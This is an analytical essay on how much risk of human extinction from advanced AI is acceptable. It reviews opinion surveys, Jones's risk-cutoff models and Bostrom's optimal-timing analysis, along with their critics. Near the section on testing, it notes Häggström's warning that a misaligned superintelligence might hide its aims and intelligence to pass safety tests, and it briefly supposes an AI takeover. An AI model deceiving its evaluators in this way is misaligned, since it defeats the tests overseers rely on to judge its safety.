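Surveys about priorities are less encouraging for people who want governments to put extinction first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good. Americans gave reasons that fit both views of the harm. The reasons they rated strongest included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die.

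When one group of Americans considered extinction risk on its own, 63% agreed that reducing it should be society's highest priority. Another group ranked it among eight issues, and on average it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, so people did not rank prevention low because they thought extinction nearly impossible. Americans said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention should be the top priority, and Chinese participants said 40% (both medians).

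Concern for living people alone does not easily explain such high thresholds. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance means 2.4 billion. Probably no ordinary social problem in the United States threatens nearly as many lives. People may doubt a government could reduce the risk by much, although 92% thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly. They may also feel a stronger duty to relieve suffering that is already happening than to prevent deaths that might never occur. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine this preference closely.

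The same team tried twice to change people's priorities. In the first experiment, the researchers began by asking some participants how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The comparison made the stakes of human extinction look larger, and the median chance these participants required for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. But they did not give extinction higher priority relative to ordinary issues. In the second experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson did not change their priorities either, although it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

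The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But the groups that received no lesson gave quite different answers in the two experiments, held only two months apart. On a scale from −3 (put the ordinary issue first) to +3 (put extinction first), one averaged +0.5 and the other −0.7. The questions asked beforehand differed between the experiments, which may have affected answers more than either lesson did.

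### When AI is the cause

It is uncertain how well any of these results apply to AI. Schubert's team asked Parfit's question without stating a cause for the catastrophe. Coleman's team mentioned AI only as one example among several and left tests of single causes to future research.

People who read about an unspecified catastrophe may not be thinking of AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that only about 9% of British adults would mention AI, while 58% would mention climate change and 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

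People respond differently when a question names AI. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. In an earlier round, 69% thought AI might harm future generations and 51% thought it might harm them personally. Participants may have expected AI to become more dangerous later, so this difference does not show that they cared more about future people than about themselves.

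Naming AI as the cause might also change how people compare the two differences, since survivors could hardly rebuild if the AI system stayed in control. In a fair test, researchers would have to tell participants whether people had shut the AI down and whether machines would carry on a civilization after the last human died.

### Whether popular judgments are evidence about what is right

Most of these participants were volunteers on paid survey websites. Schubert's British sample had an average age of 37 and was only 35% female, and the Chinese survey had just 143 participants. Nobody had to give up anything as a result of their answers. The median American in one of Coleman's surveys thought that 11% of the world's income should go to reducing extinction risk, roughly the share spent on health care. The same people probably would not vote for the taxes needed to fund that spending.

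The 71 people committed to reducing existential risk show a link between answers and behaviour. But Schubert's team recruited them because of that commitment, so their answers cannot show whether finding extinction uniquely bad leads people to act or whether working on the problem changes how they see it.

Even perfect surveys would not settle which view is correct. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and people's intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. Some intuitions are clearly unreliable. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants compared 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who suffered almost as badly. On average they preferred the larger population, apparently because its average level of suffering was slightly lower. But when the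 researchers asked about the principle in general terms, participants said that adding such unhappy people would be bad.

Surveys can help check what philosophers say about common sense. Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is morally neutral, and some use this intuition to support person-affecting views. If most people do not share it, that support is weaker, although the views could still be right for other reasons.

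Judgments that survive careful thought probably deserve more weight than first reactions. Schubert and colleagues suggest that opinions about extinction may be "relatively unstable" partly because most people have hardly thought about it. In their experiments, people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That is only a correlation, but Caviola's team tested the effect of reflection by telling some participants to reflect and others to rely on intuition. Participants compared 1,000 extremely happy people with the same people plus 1,000 less happy ones. Those relying on intuition favoured the smaller population, with an average of 3.3 on a scale where 4 meant that both were equally good. Those told to reflect averaged 3.9. Reflection moved people towards counting every happy life, but on average they still did not prefer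 the larger population.

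## How large a risk of extinction each view accepts

A patient can sensibly agree to an operation that has a 2% chance of killing them if it will probably give them many more years. Advanced AI poses a similar choice for everyone at once, since it might make people far richer and healthier or kill them all. The *risk cutoff* is the highest one-time chance of extinction at which building advanced AI still does more good than harm on average.

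In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) calculates values for this cutoff ranging from about 1% to more than 90%. The value depends largely on his assumptions about how much people gain from extra wealth and whether AI also lengthens their lives.

### Why extra wealth is worth less and less

An extra thousand dollars helps a family living on $2,000 a year far more than it helps a millionaire. Economists call this *diminishing returns to consumption*, where consumption means everything people buy and use. If returns diminish quickly, even enormous economic growth adds little to the lives of people who are already fairly rich, so they should accept only a small risk of extinction to get it.

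Jones uses a number called gamma (γ) to measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person's consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as valuable to that person if gamma is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. With a gamma of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a higher gamma, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

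The ceiling on acceptable risk depends on how good life is now compared with being dead. In the working-paper version of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) estimates this from the *value of a statistical life*, the amount of money that agencies assign to saving one expected life. Agencies base it on what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, this value is about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of average consumption.

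Suppose that being dead scores 0 and a year of life at today's average American consumption scores 6. With a gamma of 2, a year of life then scores

7 − 1/*c*,

where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Doubling consumption raises the score from 6 to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9. Even unlimited wealth cannot raise it above 7, so people have at most one point to gain from becoming richer and six to lose by dying. With a gamma of 3, the ceiling is 6.5. With a gamma of 1, there is no ceiling, and ten times today's consumption scores 8.3.

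### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones first imagines that people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year, it makes them 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says these risk figures are "completely made up". At first, a year of life is worth six times what people consume in a year, so a 1% chance of dying is as bad as losing 6% of their consumption, and the 10% gain is worth the risk. But as people get richer, their lives become more valuable compared with the things they buy. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

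With a gamma of 1, people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the danger is as bad as losing 12% of their consumption.

This calculation assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a commentary on the paper, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which in one case reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

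Jones's second model includes ordinary growth and makes the choice all or nothing. If people never build the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If they do build it, they face the whole risk of extinction immediately. If they survive, they get either 10% growth or unlimited consumption, and the AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the risk cutoff in each case.

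| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a gamma of 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and most estimates of gamma are above 1, so the lower two rows are more believable. In those rows, unlimited consumption is worth only slightly more risk than 10% growth, because 10% growth would bring people close to the ceiling within a few decades.

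Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much lower cutoff of 0.28%, even though they assume 30% growth and a gamma of only 1.5. With the same growth, their cutoff is 45% if gamma is 1 and about 0.001% if it is 2. Their result differs from Jones's mainly because of how they value life. Their assumptions imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for the average American. When people buy safer cars or take dangerous jobs for higher pay, they act as if a year of life is worth less than that. Jones's cutoffs of a few per cent are therefore easier to defend if growth is AI's only benefit.

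### Why longer lives raise the cutoff so much

If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy in Jones's model doubles from 100 years to 200. With a gamma of 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra wealth can only improve years that are already good, and it improves them less and less. An extra year of life, however, is worth about as much as a year that extinction would take away. Suppose someone has 40 good years left and AI would give them 80 if it did not kill them. If *p* is the chance that it kills them, the gamble breaks even when

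(1 − *p*) × 80 = 40,

so they should accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones's figure is lower because later years count for less in the model, which makes the doubled lifespan worth only about a third more. That alone justifies a risk of 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%. Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches a cutoff of about 97% for people now alive by assuming a far greater extension of life.

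Adding the risk of ordinary death to the risk of extinction makes sense for an individual, but the total can hide the threat to humanity's survival. Suppose AI cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% a year to 0.5% but brings a 0.3% yearly chance of extinction. Each person's total risk of dying falls to 0.8% a year, so everyone alive is safer, and the change is good on the present-lives view. But it leaves humanity with only about a 5% chance of surviving the next thousand years, which is a disaster on the long-future view.

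### Why the long-future view accepts almost no risk for wealth

Jones gives a short formula for the case in which AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives:

cutoff = 1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1)*v*) × 1 ÷ (1 + (γ − 1)*g* ÷ *r*).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, *g* is the normal growth rate, and *r* is the effective discount rate, the yearly rate at which the total well-being of later years loses weight. Impatience raises *r*. Deaths also raise it, because they leave fewer people alive to benefit later, and births lower it. With a gamma of 2, a *v* of 6, and 2% for both *g* and *r*, the cutoff is

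1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or about 7%.

The first fraction is the cutoff if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are today. Unlimited wealth would raise their score from 6 to 7, so they could accept up to a one-in-seven risk of extinction to get it. The second fraction allows for ordinary growth, which would eventually provide much of the same gain without AI.

As the discount rate falls, the second fraction shrinks. The cutoff is 1/7 × 1/21, or 0.7%, at a rate of 0.1% a year, 0.07% at a rate of 0.01%, and zero at a rate of zero. Even without AI, 200 years of 2% growth would make people more than fifty times as rich as today and give them 6.98 of the possible 7 points. AI would only bring that wealth sooner, whereas extinction would eliminate all the years of life that followed. So someone who holds the long-future view should accept almost no risk of extinction for wealth alone.

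If only people alive today count, the cutoff stays above zero even if they are perfectly patient. They die at 1% a year in the model, and nobody born later replaces them in the calculation, so *r* is still 1%. The cutoff is then 1/7 × 1/3, or 4.8%. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones's equations give a cutoff of 52%.

In Growiec and Prettner's results, a higher discount rate can justify building an AI that is certain to cause human extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, a gamma of 1.5 and 30% growth, building it is worthwhile if extinction comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over, because everything after that date makes up less than 0.3% of the discounted total. People alive today would probably lose nothing, but anyone who wants humanity to survive would strongly object.

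### The surprising cutoff above 90%

Putting more weight on the future can either lower or raise the cutoff in Jones's model. When Jones reduces the discount rate in the case of unlimited consumption with a gamma of 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%.

The reason is that Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year, forever. After a thousand years, it would be about 150 times as large as without AI, and after ten thousand years, more than 10²¹ times. In Jones's example, the effective discount rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI about eleven times as valuable. Nearly all of that value comes from additional people rather than from longer lives for people now alive.

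Jones recognizes this concern and offers a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year. If people live twice as long, the population doubles once and then stays constant. With no discounting, total well-being also doubles, so a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50%, which is less extreme but still far higher than most longtermists would consider.

They have good reason to reject both results, because Jones assumes that without AI, people will never live longer than they do now. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans in 500 years, AI would only bring the doubling forward by 500 years. In a billion-year future, the cutoff in the second example would fall from 50% to one in four million (500 ÷ 2 billion).

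The size of the population may also depend on food, energy or space rather than on how long people live. In that case, if people lived twice as long, only half as many could be born. The total number of years lived would stay the same, so longer lives would give a total utilitarian no benefit to weigh against the risk of extinction.

A longtermist should accept a very high cutoff only if long lives or a large population would never be possible without AI. Even then, waiting would be better if it made the AI safer. Jones says it may be best to delay until people cannot reduce the risk any further, and that the cutoffs apply from that point.

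### One extinction or many separate deaths

In Jones's models, as in Bostrom's calculations, a 10% chance of human extinction is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think the two are different, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

A 4.9% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 392 million expected deaths. If a company offered the world 10% growth in exchange for the certain death of 392 million people chosen at random, most people would surely refuse. Someone who would refuse cannot use Jones's model to justify a 4.9% chance of extinction.

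Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary explanation for the feeling that the two are different. If some members of a group die, the survivors can have more children, but if all of them die together, no one is left to do so. Natural selection may therefore have favoured a stronger aversion to risks that everyone shares. This might explain why people have the feeling, but it does not show that the feeling is correct.

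Someone who holds the present-lives view and treats the two cases alike can use the same cutoffs for disasters that leave survivors. For example, a 10% chance of an AI takeover that kills half of all people gives each person a 5% risk of death. With a gamma of 2, that risk is slightly too high if AI brings only 10% growth, but far below the cutoff if AI also halves the death rate, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether AI would make people live longer.

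### Who would gain and who would decide

The cutoffs in the table are for a person with average American consumption. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports Jones's view that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones, because extra money is worth more to people who have little. With a gamma of 2, the formula for unlimited consumption gives a cutoff of 7% for the average American, 14% for someone who consumes half as much, and 0.7% for someone who consumes ten times as much.

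This assumes that everyone shares in the gains. If the owners of AI companies kept all the profits and only rich people could afford the new medicine, a poor farmer would face the same risk of death but gain nothing, so the farmer's cutoff would be zero.

Jones says that AI entrepreneurs might take gambles that the average person would refuse. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide whether to go ahead with AI, and think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally high tolerance of existential risk. Even cautious leaders might feel that competition forced them to go ahead.

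Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction the way a patient can refuse a dangerous operation. A reader of Häggström's blog wrote that they would "absolutely accept 1%" as the risk of extinction and would seriously consider 20% for a large enough gain. Häggström doubted that most people would agree, and replied that developers should at least ask people's permission first. He also thought it wishful to expect the risk to be as low as 1%, or even 20%, under anything like present conditions.

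It is hard to say what permission would require. A majority vote would still expose the minority who voted against, as well as children too young to vote. Requiring everyone to agree would give each person a veto, and airlines could not operate by that standard, since a plane can crash on people who never agreed to the risk. Refusing to build AI also has victims who did not consent, such as a woman with incurable cancer for whom the system might have found a cure. The need for consent therefore makes it very hard to justify letting a few executives choose a level of risk for eight billion people based on their own appetite for risk, but it does not show that the only acceptable risk is zero.

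Some philosophers think people should be more cautious when they choose for others. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future* (2024) discusses Lara Buchak's proposal that people should, by default, be highly risk-avoidant in such choices. Applying this proposal to people alive today would lower the maximum acceptable risk of extinction from building AI.

The same rule might have the opposite effect when applied to future people. Richard Pettigrew argues that it pushes total utilitarians towards preferring early extinction, because a long future might be terrible. Mogensen rejects the claim that respect for other people's attitudes requires this much caution on behalf of future generations. One of his reasons is that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's interests under such a rule when the number of people can vary.

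### What people would accept

An online poll that Public First carried out for Politico in September 2026 suggests that many Americans would give up some of the benefits of AI for greater safety. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported the results in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). In the poll, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. A larger share, 48%, supported a pause in developing more advanced systems, while 31% wanted development to continue. Some 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

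Perhaps few of these people want to give up AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

Opinions of AI overall are less favourable. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of adults surveyed in 2025 thought advanced AI would probably cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards.

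A risk cutoff is hard to work out from such answers because they combine how dangerous people think AI is with how much danger they would accept. Someone who would accept a 5% risk might support a pause because he thinks the risk is 40%, while someone who thinks the risk is only 1% might support a pause because he considers even that too high. It would be better to ask people for the highest chance of extinction they would accept, first in exchange for faster growth and then for a life twice as long. If Jones is right about the value of longer life, the second answer should be much higher.

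Safety regulators have long set limits of this kind for other industries. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to one in a billion per hour of flight. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A plant at the upper limit would take about 500 years to reach a total risk of 4.9%, Jones's cutoff for 10% growth with a gamma of 2.

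A nuclear plant offers far less than 10% growth, so a stricter limit makes sense even by Jones's reasoning. But a nuclear accident would leave nearly everyone alive. AI developers usually avoid stating an acceptable probability. They set thresholds for what a system can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards when a system reaches them.

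## When to build superintelligence and what waiting costs

Jones's cutoffs apply to the choice of whether to build advanced AI at all. People can also choose when to build it, and waiting might make it safer. Bostrom has analysed the timing twice. In 2003 he mostly considered the effects on everyone who could ever live, and in 2026 he considered only the effects on people already alive.

### Ten trillion lives a second

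Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by noting that stars radiate energy into space that nobody uses. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then prevent more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. If minds could run on computers, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

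Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, although this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. A delay loses only a few years of a future that extinction would end entirely. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Realistic delays would last years or decades, so a utilitarian who counts every future life should always choose safety over speed. According to an Effective Altruism Forum page also called *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase to mean the future lost through extinction rather than through delay.

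The essay also considers the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway count. If nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about forty years of life from each living person. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as poverty and disease, very important but not overriding. He also thought it overconfident to give less than a 1% chance to a breakthrough that would let some living people survive that long, and they might then gain billions of years of experience. On this view, humanity has to survive and today's people have to live long enough to benefit, so speed matters as well as safety. The 2003 essay did not say how to balance the two.

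### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) quantifies that balance. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may have only months to live without a bypass. The operation could kill her, but if it works she gains many healthy years. People who never build superintelligence will likewise still die, mostly of age and disease. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers have used, because anyone can survive roulette by refusing to play.

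Several readers of the paper pointed out an important flaw in the comparison with surgery. A patient who dies in surgery leaves her children and everyone else alive, whereas the worst outcome of launching a superintelligence would kill everyone.

The simplest model in the paper has two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would still die in accidents, but on average they would live for another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

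(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

Bostrom has since said that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis would be misleading. The model shows only that average life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out the option of waiting.

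### How long to wait while AI becomes safer

A patient might postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method, at the risk of dying first. In Bostrom's second model, the chance that a launch kills everyone falls each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other things. The best launch date is the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. It comes after a delay of

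*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years give *m*₀ = 1/40 = 0.025 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

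Suppose that the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* equal to 0.1054. Then

*t*\* = (1/0.1054) × ln[0.2 × 0.1304 ÷ 0.0243] ≈ 0.7 years,

or about eight months. By then the risk has fallen only to 18.6%.

The delay is short because another year of waiting does about as much harm as good. It lowers the risk from the launch by two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving an earlier launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about two points. Once the risk falls to 18.6%, waiting longer shortens people's lives on average.

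The initial risk changes how long people should wait but not that stopping point. If the risk starts at 50%, they should wait 9.4 years for it to fall to 18.6%, but if it starts at 5%, they should launch immediately. The stopping point itself depends on how fast the risk falls. If it falls by 50% a year, people should wait until it reaches 3.4%, which takes 3.9 years from 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces it so little that people should launch at any risk below 69%. So waits are short when progress is very fast or very slow, and longest in between.

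However, the model's death rate is too high for short delays. A steady 2.5% a year produces an average of 40 remaining years, but among eight billion people it means 200 million deaths in the first year. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short wait than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.8% in the formula, the best delay is about eleven years and the risk at launch is about 6%. The true best delay would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but it is much closer to ten years than to eight months. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on people's average remaining years and not on how their deaths are spread over time.

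### If only humanity's survival mattered

*Optimal Timing* has no matching calculation for the long-future view. Bostrom had planned one but set it aside for future work "which might never get done".

A simple illustration, which is not in the paper, shows how different the answer could be. Keep the 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, but choose the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. Deaths from old age drop out of the sum, because new generations replace the people who die. Waiting still has a cost, since an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might wipe out humanity first. Assume that this background risk is 0.1% a year and that a successful superintelligence would end it. In the formula, 0.001 replaces *m*₀ and zero replaces *m*₁:

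(1/0.1054) × ln[0.2 × 0.1064 ÷ 0.001] ≈ 29 years.

The risk at launch is then 0.9%. Humanity has about a 96% chance of surviving both dangers, compared with 81% if it launches after eight months. But at today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during those 29 years, and many of them might otherwise have lived for centuries.

The best delay depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk is 1% a year, the best delay is eight years. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics come to about 0.03% a year, which makes it 40 years. A delay of millions of years would never make sense in this model, even though *Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The lost time would hardly matter, but another disaster would almost certainly happen during such a long wait.

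### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications to the model for living people. The table gives the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year, for four levels of starting risk. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
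| Later years count 3% less each year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting later years of life reduces the benefit of superintelligence. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth only 32.6 years at today's value, and 40 more years are worth 18.2. Superintelligence then offers less than twice as much discounted life, instead of 35 times as much, and the risk threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. The very high thresholds therefore depend on people caring as much about a year of life a thousand years from now as about next year.

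If life after the launch is better as well as longer, waiting has another drawback, because people spend more time living less well. But further improvements in quality have less and less effect on the best launch date. Once life after the launch is long and good enough, the best date depends mainly on how likely people are to reach it, and making that life a thousand times better hardly changes the date.

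The last row shows the results for cautious people. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, even if heads also paid $10,000. Bostrom models this caution by valuing each extra year slightly less than the one before, using an estimate from health economics research. This lengthens the wait only modestly. With a starting risk of 50%, cautious people wait 8.4 years instead of 6.7 and still launch when the risk is about 21%.

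### Before and after the system exists

Nobody can launch a superintelligence today, so the delay includes both the time until someone can build one and any pause between building it and putting it to wide use. Bostrom expects safety to improve faster during a pause than during the earlier wait. Researchers now have to work on weaker systems and guess what later ones will be like. Once they have the superintelligence, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Progress slows after they make the easiest improvements.

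In one of his examples, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system exists.

If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the example, the faster plan leads to a launch four and a half years sooner, with a risk of 10.5% rather than 9.4%. That is a good trade for people now alive, but by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, saving four and a half years comes nowhere near justifying the extra percentage point of risk.

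The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes will follow the system's arrival. He gives reasons to expect one but has no data on its size. Developers would also have to be willing to stop just when their system became most valuable.

In a further model, people learn how dangerous the system is by testing it. At the start, they consider seven values for its risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. People launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance.

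In the example with the system five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another example, good results let people launch two years sooner, at a slightly higher average risk. These tests work only if a dangerous system cannot pass by deception. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide both its aims and its intelligence, in which case the most dangerous systems could be among those that pass.

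### Why old and young people want different dates

An 80-year-old who waits ten years for a safer launch will probably not live to see it, while a 20-year-old almost certainly will. Suppose one person has 10 years left on average, another has 60, and the risk falls by 10% a year. By the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 48% for the older person and 13% for the younger. If the risk starts at 50%, that means a delay of about four months for the older person and nearly thirteen years for the younger.

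The real gap between young and old is wider than in the model, which gives the younger person a 1.7% chance of dying each year. A 30-year-old American's actual chance is between 0.1% and 0.2%, so waiting is much safer for young people than the model implies.

People who are ill or very poor also have reasons to prefer an early launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that *prioritarianism*, a view of justice that gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, favours a shorter wait because the worst off include many people who are sick or near death. That argument assumes that they would get the new medicine.

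The argument also changes if living past about 70 adds little to a person's life. A 75-year-old would then gain little from a cure for ageing, while a 20-year-old could still lose fifty important years. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best delay much longer. He rejects it because old age seems less worth having mainly when it brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

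Family ties soften the conflict. A grandfather may accept a delay for his granddaughter's sake, although he will probably die before the launch, and she may want an earlier launch for his sake. Bostrom thinks these feelings roughly cancel out across the population. That is plausible for living relatives, but it leaves out the grandchildren a 25-year-old hopes to have. Concern for them could only lengthen the wait, as long as waiting makes them more likely to be born.

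The conflict also affects who should decide. Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each group of leaders might find it prudent to wait a few decades and then hand over to successors who reason the same way, so old and sick people would lose out every time. The opposite danger is that a few ageing billionaires might hurry because they didn't have long to live.

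### Whether the calculation asks the right question

Häggström calls the paper's statement that it covers only existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He writes that if critics attack the advice to hurry, its author can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while readers in power may take the advice literally. He particularly fears that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, will read it as encouragement. He also thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

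Bostrom does not seem to have answered Häggström directly, but he has answered readers who made similar complaints. He says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, or the one he endorses overall, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view and so is worth working out separately. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in support of faster AI development, he called that "plausible". In the paper, he writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire.

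That is a fair defence of the paper's mathematics but a weaker one of its wording, because sentences such as the one comparing superintelligence to surgery omit the condition that only living people count.

#### Killing most people so that a few can live longer

One reader took literally Bostrom's suggestion that the probability of doom can stand for the share of people killed. On that reading, if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking, so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 more years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the 3% who survive the killing could have children.

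Bostrom replies that his simplest model leaves out how benefits are shared and was not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same. Random killing would also leave some people with far more than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

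The difference between killing someone deliberately and exposing them to a risk is real, but it becomes hard to rely on when the risk is 97%, or even 20%, and the people imposing it know the odds. The later models have the same problem, since a launch at a risk of 18.6% means about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

#### Wanting the world to go on

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than long and healthy lives. They also want their children to be happy, the world to be understandable, and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours speed, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He says the wish for the world to continue belongs in an analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he has not written.

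That last answer is too large a concession. Some people alive today want humanity to survive, and a present-lives view that counts what people care about, as well as how long they live, has to include that wish. It could then favour a much longer delay without giving any weight to people who do not yet exist.

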